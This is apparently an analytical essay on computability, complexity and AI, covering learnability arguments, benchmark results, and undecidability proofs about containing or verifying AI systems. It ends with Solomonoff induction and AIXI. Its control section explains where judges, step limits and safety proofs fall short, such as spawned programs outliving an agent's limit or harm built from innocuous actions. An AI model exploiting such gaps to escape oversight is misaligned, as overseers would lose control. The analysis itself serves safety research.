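1. We receive samples of pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. Either some short, fast program always predicts y from x, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which.
2. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the human's behaviour, and give the samples to a learner that solves AI-by-Learning.
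3. Test the learner's program on new pairs. If it does noticeably better than a coin, a good short program exists. If repeated attempts all fail, there is almost certainly none.
4. A fast learner would therefore give a fast solution to an NP-hard problem, which is believed to be impossible.

Guerzhoy objects to step 2. The learner was supposed to work on human behaviour, but Perfect-vs-Chance can supply pairs from any distribution that a fast program can generate. A system might learn human behaviour and fail completely on those pairs. The theorem therefore rules out a fast learner that works for *every* such distribution, and computer scientists already knew that some easily computed functions are not learnable. The theorem does not show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular SAT formula hard because SAT is NP-complete, without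 checking whether its clauses have only two variables, which would make it easy.

He also points out that the proof uses no facts about humans. If we replace "human behaviour" with "labels of photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection, the same steps "prove" that nobody can train a program to classify those photographs, which neural networks have done since 2012. The steps would also apply to the trivial task of deciding whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

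Van Rooij and colleagues argued that their idealised conditions make Dr Ingenia's task easier than the real one, so the real task must be at least as hard. Guerzhoy replies that the conditions make her task easier in some ways but may make it harder in others, since she has to cope with arbitrary data instead of human data. This objection seems decisive against using the theorem as a bound on real AI projects.

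According to the Dutch-language site Neerlandistiek (2024), van Rooij stated the result more cautiously in a talk, saying that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". But an abstract on the conference site MathPsych omits this condition and concludes that AI systems created in the short run are "at best decoys".

Someone might try to repair the proof by finding human behaviour that is hard to learn. For example, people can follow algorithms with pen and paper, including some that scramble data so thoroughly that nobody could infer the method from inputs and outputs alone. Guerzhoy answers that the learner's data may include the intermediate steps, and that code for such algorithms usually exists already. If a person encrypts a message with a secret random key, no learner can predict the result, but no human observer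 can either. A successful repair would need behaviour that is both provably hard to learn and important for intelligence. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-like behaviour is learnable.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems imply that no learner is better than any other when we average over all possible functions. For example, there are eight three-bit inputs, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them with 0s and 1s. Suppose a learner has seen six of the labels. The other two could be 00, 01, 10 or 11, all of which fit the data. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets one of the two labels right on average across these four possibilities, however successful its earlier predictions were.

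If we know that the label always copies one of the three bits, only three functions remain. We can look up the label of 100. If it is 1, the label copies the first bit. If it is 0, we look up the label of 010, which is 1 if the label copies the second bit and 0 if it copies the third. We therefore need at most two examples to predict every other label.

A learner's inductive bias is its set of assumptions about which patterns are likely. Guerzhoy gives the example of convolutional neural networks, which researchers believe learn easily from photographs because their design suits natural images. These networks apply the same small pattern detectors all over an image, which makes sense because an edge or an eye looks much the same wherever it appears.

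The theorems average over all functions with equal weight, and nearly all functions are patternless. A function that maps 30-bit inputs to single bits has a table of about 1.07 billion labels. By the counting argument used for Kolmogorov complexity, fewer than one such table in 2^1,000,000 has a description more than a million bits shorter than itself. Photographs, sentences and chess moves are much more regular than a typical table. A learner can therefore be good at a wide range of real tasks without being good on average over all functions, much as a solver can be general without being universal.

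Some broad learners may still fail. Guerzhoy accepts that we may never find a suitable inductive bias for training AGI, but he knows of no proof that none exists.

### Gwern's case that complexity is no bar to AI

Some writers accept that machines may become intelligent but think that computational complexity will keep them from having much effect. Gwern reconstructs their argument as a chain of premises:

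1. Most tasks an intelligent agent must solve are in hard complexity classes.
2. Agents can solve only small instances of such tasks.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger instances than the others.
4. Solving slightly larger instances brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.

Premise 3 has some basis. If a task takes 2ⁿ steps for an input of size n, a thousand times more computing power increases the largest manageable n by only about ten. But complexity classes leave out the constant factors that determine how fast a particular program runs, and they don't measure what an agent gains from a better result. Premise 1 also depends on requiring exact answers in the worst case. An agent can often accept an approximation, use a method suited to the data it has, or change the task. For example, a warehouse owner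 can paint lines on the floor for a robot to follow instead of building one that navigates as well as a person.

Gwern uses chess ratings to show how a modest advantage can accumulate. In 2016 the chess program Komodo was rated about 3,358, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, had peaked at 2,882. Neither could play perfectly, but the rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. If we ignore draws, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

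The writer Ramez Naam supposed that the difficulty of designing an intelligence might grow with the square of its level. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only 1.4 times as intelligent as the team, or 70% of its own level. Gwern objects that the AI could copy itself and get a successor at 100% of its level. A copy is not an improvement, so this doesn't prove that AI systems would keep getting more intelligent. But many copies can do more work than one, and Naam's calculation assumes a fixed supply of computing power.

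Gwern concludes that complexity theory shows at most that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent. Setting a useful limit on AI would require estimating how much performance a given amount of computing power yields on particular tasks, and what that performance is worth. The essay is a convincing reply to arguments based on complexity classes alone. Its examples of compounding advantages are weaker evidence about how powerful AI will be, because a real agent may also run short of data, money or time for experiments.

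### Mathematics as a test

Mathematics is a good test of partial methods because no program can decide, for every mathematical sentence, whether it is provable. If undecidability prevented broad competence, we would expect it to do so in mathematics.

The hardest tier of FrontierMath, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems that can take specialists weeks. In Epoch AI's 2025 comparison, *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13%. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) explains that Epoch then corrected 12 of the problems and removed 7, leaving 43. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026) reported that Epoch scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 88% on the corrected set. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives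 that model's score as 98%, which would mean it missed one of the 41 private problems.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems, which is a reason for caution about its models' scores. But on the earlier version of Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 55% on the problems OpenAI could not see and 25% on those it could, so there was no sign that access helped.

The Tier 4 problems already had answers, so undecidability can't explain why models failed to solve some of them. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the person who wrote one of the unsolved problems thought models got it wrong because they made a plausible assumption and did not try to prove it.

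A newer test uses questions whose answers were unknown. Paul Erdős posed hundreds of mathematical problems, and Thomas Bloom maintains a website about them. He chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on two, and the other four models on none.

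In further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, Astra solved three more. One of them, which goes back to 1931, concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also has this property, and its largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that for any fraction, however small, some sets have a largest member below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

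These tests show the three-way trade-off in practice. An accepted Lean proof is always right unless the checker or the formal statement of the problem is faulty, but in the main run 66 of Astra's 68 attempts ended without one that met the budget. OpenAI made a different trade-off in October 2026, when it released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had tried about 4,000 problems. Some had no Lean proof, and according to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), three of these were later withdrawn. One of the released results concerns Hilbert's tenth problem, an undecidable problem that asks for an algorithm to decide whether an equation has whole-number solutions.

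Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of Bloom's 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release. All 17 problems had been unsolved less than three months earlier, so the lack of a solution then was poor evidence that they could not be solved.

It is also poor evidence about the other 51. No single conjecture is undecidable, since some program always prints the right verdict on it. At most, a conjecture can be independent of a given set of axioms, which then neither prove nor disprove it. Adamczewski and Bloom note that any of the conjectures could in principle be independent of Lean's axioms. They mention this possibility for the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which asks how many colours it takes to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. Mathematicians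 know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, but the usual axioms may not settle which. A failed search doesn't establish independence, which would need its own proof, just as an hour of running doesn't establish that a program will never halt.

Failed attempts also have more ordinary explanations. Two of Astra's five solutions came in only one of three attempts, and the five together took over $220,000 of computing, compared with about $20,000 for the main run. A model may also find an argument but be unable to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an OpenAI model's 18-page proof for another Erdős problem. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked.

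A system that solved every problem in the set would still be untested on part of mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that finding the right question is often the harder part of research mathematics.

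## What undecidability means for checking AI systems

Anyone who deploys an AI system would like to know beforehand whether it will ever cause serious harm. If causing harm is a property of what a program computes, Rice's theorem rules out a test that answers this question correctly for every program. The theorem does not establish the much stronger claim, made by some writers, that people could never be sure of controlling an advanced AI.

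### From halting to harm

The best-known version of the argument comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They imagine a machine that runs a program R on data D about the state of the world, then acts on the world according to the output. To contain the machine, a control program must block R whenever R would harm people and let it run otherwise. The control program therefore needs a subroutine, Harm, that always stops and correctly outputs whether R will do harm when run on D. A reduction from the halting problem shows that there is no such subroutine:

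1. Take any program T and any input I. We want to know whether T halts on I.
2. Write a program HaltHarm that first runs T on I and then carries out an explicitly harmful action.
3. Running T on I is harmless in itself, because it is a pure calculation with no connection to the outside world. HaltHarm therefore does harm if and only if T halts on I.
4. Run Harm on HaltHarm. The output "harmful" means that T halts on I, and "harmless" means that T runs forever.
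5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The proof is correct. Like the halting theorem, it rules out a checker that works for every program but leaves open whether somebody can check a particular AI system.

To extend their result from arbitrary programs to a superintelligent one, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that its program can simulate a universal Turing machine and that its programming language includes a harmful operation. These assumptions are not enough, because an interpreter could run any calculation it receives but skip every harmful operation, and so never do harm. For it to be undecidable whether one fixed program does harm, that program would have to behave like HaltHarm, whose harm depends on whether arbitrary calculations stop.

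*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) also argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently powerful AI model will behave unpredictably. But a system that can run unpredictable programs may still be predictable in the respects that matter. For example, a web browser can run almost any program a web page contains, but its makers design it so that the page cannot read the files on the user's disk.

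### Blocking harm without predicting it

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that, at best, we would have to accept a small but nonzero error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful. But a checker can avoid ever approving a harmful program if it is allowed to reject some harmless ones. In their simplified setting, it could approve every program whose text contains no harmful instruction and reject the rest. It would approve infinitely many programs but reject some harmless ones, such as HaltHarm when T runs forever. This would keep people safe, but it would not meet their definition of containment, which requires the control program to allow every harmless program.

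A control program could also let HaltHarm run and intervene if it reaches the harmful instruction, without first determining whether T halts. Outside this simplified setting, harmful actions aren't labelled. Whether an email or a chemical order will hurt someone depends on facts about the world, and recognising the danger in time may be very hard. That is a serious obstacle to controlling AI, but it does not come from the halting problem.

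A checker can prove that a program is harmless without simulating it, much as it can use a ranking function to prove that a loop always ends. Alfonseca and colleagues also say that a checker must simulate the program it examines, but simulating a program that runs forever never shows that it is harmless.

They acknowledge that people get by without such proofs. Nobody has proved that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war, yet people use their phones with confidence. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but accept that computability theory does not settle the question.

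### Traits outside Rice's theorem

Alfonseca and colleagues state Rice's theorem too broadly, as covering every non-trivial property of a Turing machine. Some of these properties are decidable. For example, a program can count a machine's states. Fox (2024) bases a reply on this point in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. Fox calls a trait *semantic* if any two machines that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. All other traits are *syntactic*, and Rice's theorem does not apply to them.

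Several traits people want from AI seem to be syntactic, meaning that they depend on how a machine computes and not just on its output. A machine could write a secret on its tape, erase it, and produce the same output as a machine that never handled the secret. Someone watching the tapes would learn the secret only from the first machine, so whether a machine leaks secrets depends on how it computes. Speed can matter too. Fox imagines a self-driving bus that has less than a second to choose between three disastrous paths. A program that finds the least bad path an hour later computes the right function, but too late to help the passengers.

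Fox accepts that harmlessness is undecidable if it depends only on a machine's outputs, and proves that some syntactic traits are also undecidable. But Fox argues that if containment and morality are syntactic, it remains open whether they are decidable.

For many such traits, the halting reduction proves undecidability without Rice's theorem. Suppose a program runs T on I without leaking anything, and then prints a secret. It leaks the secret exactly if T halts, so no program can decide whether arbitrary programs leak secrets. Requiring programs to finish quickly doesn't make such questions decidable. Suppose a program called Delay receives an input of n symbols, runs T on I for n steps, and does something terrible only if T has halted by then. Delay always finishes quickly, but it is safe on every input exactly if T runs forever. Fox has found a real gap in one argument, but a small change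 to the proof closes it.

### Building systems that are easier to check

Fox also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who points out that our task is not to work out how to control an arbitrary intelligent machine. People choose which machines to build. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose starting from a finite set of components that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that provably preserve it. Similarly, any formula that only adds and multiplies even numbers gives an even number, so nobody has to test each formula separately. The method covers infinitely many systems but leaves out any safe system that cannot be built from the chosen components.

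Melo and colleagues also describe a filter. A function called the judge takes the AI model's input and output and either approves or rejects the output. The system replaces a rejected output with a fixed one that the judge is known to approve. This guarantees approved outputs without any analysis of the model, as long as the model always halts, since the judge needs an output to examine. They assume a judge is available, but writing one is the hard part, and any kind of harm it fails to detect would get through.

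Their title suggests that making machines halt solves the problem, and they claim that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable too. But Delay always halts, and no program can decide, for every choice of T and I, whether it is safe on all inputs. A fixed limit on the number of steps does make such properties decidable. For example, a machine that stops within a million steps can read at most a million symbols, so only finitely many inputs make a difference, and a checker could in principle try them all.

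Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that would impose such a limit. They also suggest a utility function with a penalty that grows over time, so that continuing eventually scores worse than stopping. The counter works whatever the model does, but the penalty works only if the model maximises that utility function, which is one of the things a checker would need to establish. With either method, a system can do harm before it stops, and Melo and colleagues say that halting does not guarantee alignment.

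A more flexible approach is to require every program to come with a proof that it is safe. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is mechanical. For example, in the loop that finds a greatest common divisor, the programmer can supply the sum a + b as a ranking function, and the checker only has to confirm that each pass lowers it. But the system cannot take a safe action if the proof is too complex for the checker to accept, as Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*.

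Alfonseca and colleagues consider formal verification too restrictive for a superintelligence, which would use a general-purpose programming language and take the state of the world as its input. The language is not a fundamental obstacle, since people can prove things about particular programs in general-purpose languages. The world is a bigger problem, because the proof has to rely on assumptions about it. For example, a proof that a robot arm never hits anyone relies on assumptions about its sensors, its motors and the people nearby, and if one of them is false, the arm may still hit someone.

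### Systems that rewrite themselves

Even a proof that a system is safe today may not apply after the system changes its own code. Gumbau Mezquita's preprint, from June 2026, represents self-modification as a rule that turns any program into a successor. The rule must be computable and must always produce a successor, but the basic definition places no other limits on it. The main theorem on self-modification adds three conditions:

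- What the successor computes depends only on what the original program computes.
- A program that never answers anything counts as unsafe, and so does its successor.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

Under these conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the same safety status as its successor. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property, which is non-trivial because the program that never answers has it and a safe program with an unsafe successor does not.

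Gumbau Mezquita then claims that, under the same conditions, no algorithm can predict whether the successor is safe *even when we know that the current program is safe*. This does not follow. In the preprint's own example, "safe" means giving an answer on every input, and the rule turns each program into one that answers on no input except possibly 0. Every successor is therefore unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. It is undecidable whether the current program is safe, but the claim assumes we know that.

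The claim does hold for some other rules. Let f be a program that, given a number n, outputs 1 if T halts on I within n steps and 0 otherwise. It always answers, so it is safe in this sense. Suppose the rule turns any program into one that, given n, computes the original's outputs for 0 to n and loops forever if any of them is 1. The successor of f always answers if T runs forever on I, but not if T halts. For this rule, no algorithm can predict for every safe program whether its successor is safe.

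Gumbau Mezquita concludes more broadly in the preprint that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate of safety. A counterexample is a program that outputs only even numbers and is repeatedly modified to add 2 to every output. Each modification makes it compute a new function, but its outputs are always even. Designers can choose modification rules that preserve a safety property in the same way. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that the theorem may not apply if the system can make only a small set of permitted changes, though this would somewhat limit its ability to improve itself. Designers could also let the system install a new version only with a proof that the version is safe and keeps the same proof requirement.

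Gumbau Mezquita also argues that using a second AI to supervise the first leads to an endless regress, since an adequate supervisor would have to be just as general and therefore as hard to certify. But a proof checker can be a small, fixed program even if a far more capable system writes the proofs. The argument works better against testing. If a test covers only a system's responses to finitely many inputs, another system could give the same responses and behave badly on all other inputs. Passing the test therefore cannot prove that a system is safe, although a checker with access to the program as well may be able to.

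In reply to Melo and colleagues, Gumbau Mezquita's preprint cites a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot, which implies that no program can decide whether an arbitrary logical sentence is true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita infers that one finite machine can be checked in principle, but not all possible finite machines at once. This might matter for a system that could keep adding memory, whereas a system with a fixed memory limit can only turn into finitely many different machines.

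### One pass through a neural network

Most current AI systems are built around neural networks, which are much more restricted than arbitrary programs. In a feed-forward network, each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds constants and applies a simple function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves others unchanged. The number of layers is fixed, so a single pass always halts. If the input has L bits, a checker could in principle try all 2^L inputs, as Melo and colleagues note. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces has about 10^4,699 possible inputs of 1,000 pieces, far too many to try in practice.

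Verification programs can use the structure of the network instead. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, gives a small network that takes two numbers, x and y, and outputs

0.24 × ReLU(0.33x + 0.2y) + 0.84 × ReLU(−0.1x + 1.13y) + 0.97 × ReLU(1.03x − 1.03y) + 0.07.

The network seems to output roughly the larger of the two numbers. For x = 3 and y = 2 it gives 3.049, and for x = 4 and y = 9 it gives 9.026. Suppose we want to prove that the output is within 0.1 of the larger number whenever x and y are between 0 and 10. Each ReLU is either "on", passing its number through, or "off", giving 0, so there are at most 2³ = 8 patterns. For a given pattern, the output is a linear formula, so we can find its largest error directly. If the second ReLU is on, the error is at most 0.07. If it is off, which happens when y is less than about 0.09x, the error can be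 much larger. For x = 10 and y = 0, the network outputs 10.853, so the property is false even though both test cases satisfied it.

With 300 ReLUs there are up to 2^300 patterns, or about 2 × 10^90. A good verifier can rule out many patterns at once, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that it is NP-complete to decide whether any permitted input leads to an output of a specified kind. If such an input exists, the hard part is finding a list of which ReLUs are on. Given that list, it is easy to find an input, because only a set of linear conditions remains to be solved.

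Verifying a network means showing that *no* permitted input leads to a bad output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that this is coNP-hard, even if the network has just one layer of ReLUs and outputs a single number. A fast verification method would therefore also give a fast method for every NP problem. Earlier hardness proofs needed more layers or more outputs. These are worst-case results, so a particular network may be much easier to verify, just as many practical SAT formulas are easy to solve. Size is still a major obstacle. Bollig calls scalability essential because networks can have millions of parameters, and large language models have billions.

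A verifier also needs an exact statement of what to verify. Bollig gives the example of a network that classifies pictures of animals. To prove that it recognises dogs, we would need a mathematical definition of a picture of a dog, and with such a definition we probably wouldn't need the network. The property of never causing harm is at least as hard to define. It is easier to define narrower properties, such as that small changes to a picture don't completely change its classification, or that a lending decision doesn't depend on a sensitive characteristic.

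### Models in a loop

A language model writes text one word piece at a time until it produces a special end marker. Melo and colleagues explain that it may never produce this marker, so developers stop it after a fixed number of pieces. With this limit, questions about the model's possible outputs are decidable in principle. But developers also build agents, in which a program repeatedly calls the model, carries out the actions it chooses and feeds back the results. Unless this outer loop has its own limit, the agent may run forever.

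An agent that can read and write external memory resembles a Turing machine, with the model as the fixed table of rules and the memory as the tape. If the model could follow a universal machine's table without mistakes, and the memory could grow without limit, no program could decide for every task whether the agent would ever take a given action. Real storage is finite, so the question is decidable in theory, but exhaustive simulation would take far too long.

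A similar boundary exists for recurrent networks, which update an internal state as they read a sequence of any length. Bollig's notes include a proof that no program can decide, for every such network, whether it accepts at least one sequence. If the network stores its numbers with finite precision, it has only finitely many states, so the question becomes decidable.

Operators can limit the number of steps an agent takes, but the limit may not cover programs the agent starts on other computers, which could keep running after the agent has stopped. A judge that examines each action separately can also miss harm that results from a combination of actions. For example, deleting either a file or its backup may be acceptable while the other exists, but deleting both destroys the data. A judge that also receives the agent's history could block the second deletion. To prove in advance that the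 agent will never lose the data, a verifier would have to cover every history the agent might produce.

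## Solomonoff induction and AIXI, and the sense in which they are optimal

No program can learn every computable pattern, but theorists can define a predictor that would. Ray Solomonoff published such a definition in 1964, and in 2000 Marcus Hutter extended it to AIXI, an agent that also chooses actions. The predictor and AIXI both treat every program as a hypothesis and give shorter programs more weight. The predictor has strong guarantees whichever universal Turing machine runs the programs. AIXI has far fewer guarantees, because an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

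### Solomonoff's prior

Take a universal Turing machine U that reads its program one bit at a time and prints its output one bit at a time, never erasing anything. For any string x of observed bits, Solomonoff's prior is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

where the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x. If U has already printed x after reading 10 bits of program, we don't also count the longer programs that begin with the same 10 bits. M(x) is then the probability that U's output begins with x if we choose each bit of its program by tossing a fair coin. A particular 10-bit program comes up with probability 1/1,024, and a particular 20-bit program with a probability of about one in a million.

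The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1. Programs that conflict with the data drop out, and the others keep their relative weights. Suppose, for illustration, that U had only three programs:

| Program | Length | Output | Weight | Share at the start | Share after 0 | Share after 00 | Share after 001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 000000... | 1/4 | 62% | 62% | 89% | 0% |
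| B | 3 bits | 010101... | 1/8 | 31% | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 5 bits | 001001... | 1/32 | 8% | 8% | 11% | 100% |

The first 0 leaves the programs' shares unchanged, because all three print it. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then 31%, which is B's share. A second 0 eliminates B, and the probability of a 1 falls to 11%. When a 1 appears, only C is left, and all later predictions are certain. With the full prior they would never be completely certain, because infinitely many programs fit any finite string of data.

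We can also write the prior as a weighted average of predictors, ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) × ν(x). Each hypothesis ν gives a probability for x, so the hypotheses can include random processes, such as a coin that lands on 1 a third of the time. The weights w(ν) are the universal prior, and they are positive and add up to at most 1. A common choice is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the hypothesis.

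### What the predictions achieve

Suppose the data come from a computable probability measure μ, meaning a program can calculate the probability of any finite string. Then, with probability 1, Solomonoff's predictions converge on the true probabilities. The expected sum of the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities, over all steps, is less than about 0.35 × K(μ) plus a constant that depends on U. If K(μ) is 100 bits and we ignore the constant, the expected number of predictions that are off by 0.1 or more is below 3,500, however long the sequence.

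Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, compared the number of wrong guesses with that of an informed predictor, which knows μ from the start. If the informed predictor expects to make E errors, Solomonoff's makes fewer than

H + √(2 × E × H)

extra errors, where H is at most about 0.69 × K(μ) plus a constant. For K(μ) = 100 bits, H is about 69. If the sequence is computable, the informed predictor makes no errors and Solomonoff's makes fewer than 69. If the process is so noisy that even the informed predictor makes a million errors, the extra errors number at most about 11,800, or 1.2%.

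In this comparison, a predictor that gives the next bit a 90% probability of being 1 guesses 1 nine times out of ten. It is therefore wrong 18% of the time, whereas always guessing 1 would be wrong 10% of the time. Hutter also analysed the version that always guesses the more likely bit and proved that no other predictor can beat it by more than a similar square-root term.

Both results assume that the data come from a computable process, but a third guarantee holds for any sequence. We can measure a predictor's loss on each prediction as −log₂(q) bits, where q is the probability it gave to the bit that occurred, so 50% gives a loss of one bit and 25% a loss of two. Sterkenburg shows that a mixture's total loss exceeds that of a predictor with weight w by at most −log₂(w) bits. This is because the mixture's probability for the data is a sum that includes w times the other predictor's probability,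 so it is at least that large. In the toy example, C has a weight of 1/32, so the mixture can lose at most 5 bits more than C. On C's own sequence, it loses 3.7 bits in the first three predictions and nothing afterwards.

These bounds limit the total error, but *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* points out that they imply nothing useful about the quality of any particular prediction. The 69 errors might all come in the first 69 steps, or some might come after a million steps. The constants can also be large. If U has no programs shorter than a billion bits, the bounds are uninformative about the first billion predictions.

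Solomonoff induction is often presented as a justification of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. Sterkenburg doubts this, because the proofs require only that every hypothesis has some positive weight. Any other computable choice of positive weights gives the same kind of guarantee. Some bias is unavoidable, since infinitely many weights can add up to 1 only if nearly all of them are tiny, but the theorems don't require the larger weights to go to shorter programs.

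### Programs that stop printing

We can add a fourth program, D, to the example. D is 4 bits long, prints 00, and then either halts or runs forever without printing anything more. After the data 00, the weights of A, C and D are 8/32, 1/32 and 2/32, so M(00) = 11/32. But M(000) is only 8/32 and M(001) only 1/32. The predicted probabilities of 0 and 1 are therefore 73% and 9%, and the remaining 18% is assigned to neither. Mathematicians call a function that can lose probability in this way a semimeasure.

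Leaving out programs like D would be convenient, but *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) points out that no algorithm can identify all of them. The obstacle, as with Legg's predictor, is the halting problem, because a silent program may still print another bit.

Sterkenburg notes that a mixture of only those hypotheses that never lose probability would have the same convergence guarantee and be easier to interpret. But no program can list exactly those hypotheses. If we keep D and hypotheses like it, a program can approach M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−length) each time one prints x. M is therefore semicomputable, although the predictions M(x1)/M(x) are harder to approximate. Hutter restores the missing probability by dividing by M(x0) + M(x1) instead of M(x), which gives 89% and 11% in the example, the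 same as without D.

### AIXI

An agent interacts with its environment in cycles. At step t it takes an action a_t and receives a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a reward r_t between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that chooses an action for every possible history of actions and percepts. An environment ν gives the probability of each percept, given the history and the latest action. AIXI's beliefs are a mixture of the same form as Solomonoff's,

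ξ(e_1 ... e_t | a_1 ... a_t) = Σ w(ν) × ν(e_1 ... e_t | a_1 ... a_t),

which includes every computable environment.

The agent also needs a discount function, which weights the reward at step t by γ_t. With geometric discounting, each weight is a fixed fraction of the one before. If the fraction is 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about 35% of an immediate one. Discounting keeps the total finite even if the agent runs forever.

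For an agent with a lifetime of m steps, AIXI's action at step t is the a_t that maximises

Σ_{e_t} max_{a_{t+1}} Σ_{e_{t+1}} ... max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (γ_t r_t + ... + γ_m r_m) × ξ(e_t ... e_m | history, a_t ... a_m).

This calculation, called expectimax, alternates between averaging over possible percepts and choosing the best action for each case, so later choices can depend on what the agent has learned by then. A best policy exists even for an infinite lifetime if the discount weights have a finite sum and there are finitely many actions and percepts.

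A small example shows how expectimax handles exploration. An agent chooses between two levers at each step. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The right lever either always gives 1 or always gives 0, and the agent assigns a 40% probability to the first possibility. With one step left, the right lever has an expected reward of 0.4, so the agent pulls the left. With two steps left and no discounting, pulling the left lever twice gives a total of 1. Trying the right lever first has an expected total of 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, because the agent can switch to the left if it gets nothing. The agent therefore explores without needing a separate rule for exploration.

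But it won't explore if it assigns too low a probability to the good outcome. With an infinite lifetime and a discount factor of 0.9, it tries the right lever only if that probability is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the probability starts at 5%, it pulls the left lever forever, and since doing so gives it no information about the right one, its belief never changes.

Missing probability matters more for an agent than for a predictor. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which the weight of rewards halves with each step. A safe action gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 50% chance that no further percept arrives. AIXI's formula counts missing percepts as zero reward, so always taking the risky action is worth 2/3, while always taking the safe one is worth 1. If we instead rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1, as Hutter did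 for prediction, always taking the risky action would be worth 2. Some researchers interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide, and suggest that the missing probability could equally represent complete ignorance about what happens next.

### Highest expected reward and the Legg-Hutter measure

By definition, no policy has a higher expected reward than AIXI under AIXI's own prior. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter turned this average into a measure of intelligence, which they describe informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The score of a policy π is

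Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) × V(π, ν),

where V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward of π in environment ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. No policy scores exactly 0 or 1, because some environments always pay the full reward and others never pay anything.

AIXI has the highest possible score on the intelligence measure Υ because Υ is the expected reward under the mixture, which AIXI maximizes by definition. The same property is also called "balanced Pareto optimality". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses AIXI as the upper limit of machine intelligence as measured by Υ, while acknowledging that neither AIXI nor Υ is computable.

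Computable policies can come as close to AIXI's score as we like. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards after the first 44 steps carry less than 1% of the total weight. A table of AIXI's actions for every possible history of up to 44 steps would therefore score within 0.01 of the maximum. Such a table exists, though this argument doesn't show how to fill it in.

### Priors that stop AIXI from exploring

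The Legg-Hutter score depends on the weights w(ν), and these depend on the universal machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that this dependence can be extreme. Their main construction, the dogmatic prior, makes AIXI imitate almost any computable policy:

1. Choose a computable policy π, such as "do nothing", and a small number ε, such as 0.01.
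2. Define an environment called Hell. As long as the agent follows π, Hell produces percepts with the same probabilities as an ordinary universal mixture ξ. If the agent ever deviates from π, it receives a reward of 0 forever.
3. Form a new mixture that gives Hell a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2. Every computable environment still has a positive weight, so this is a legitimate universal prior.
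4. While the agent follows π, Hell and ξ predict its percepts equally well, so no evidence can change their relative weights. The agent continues to give Hell a probability of 1/(1 + ε), or 99%.
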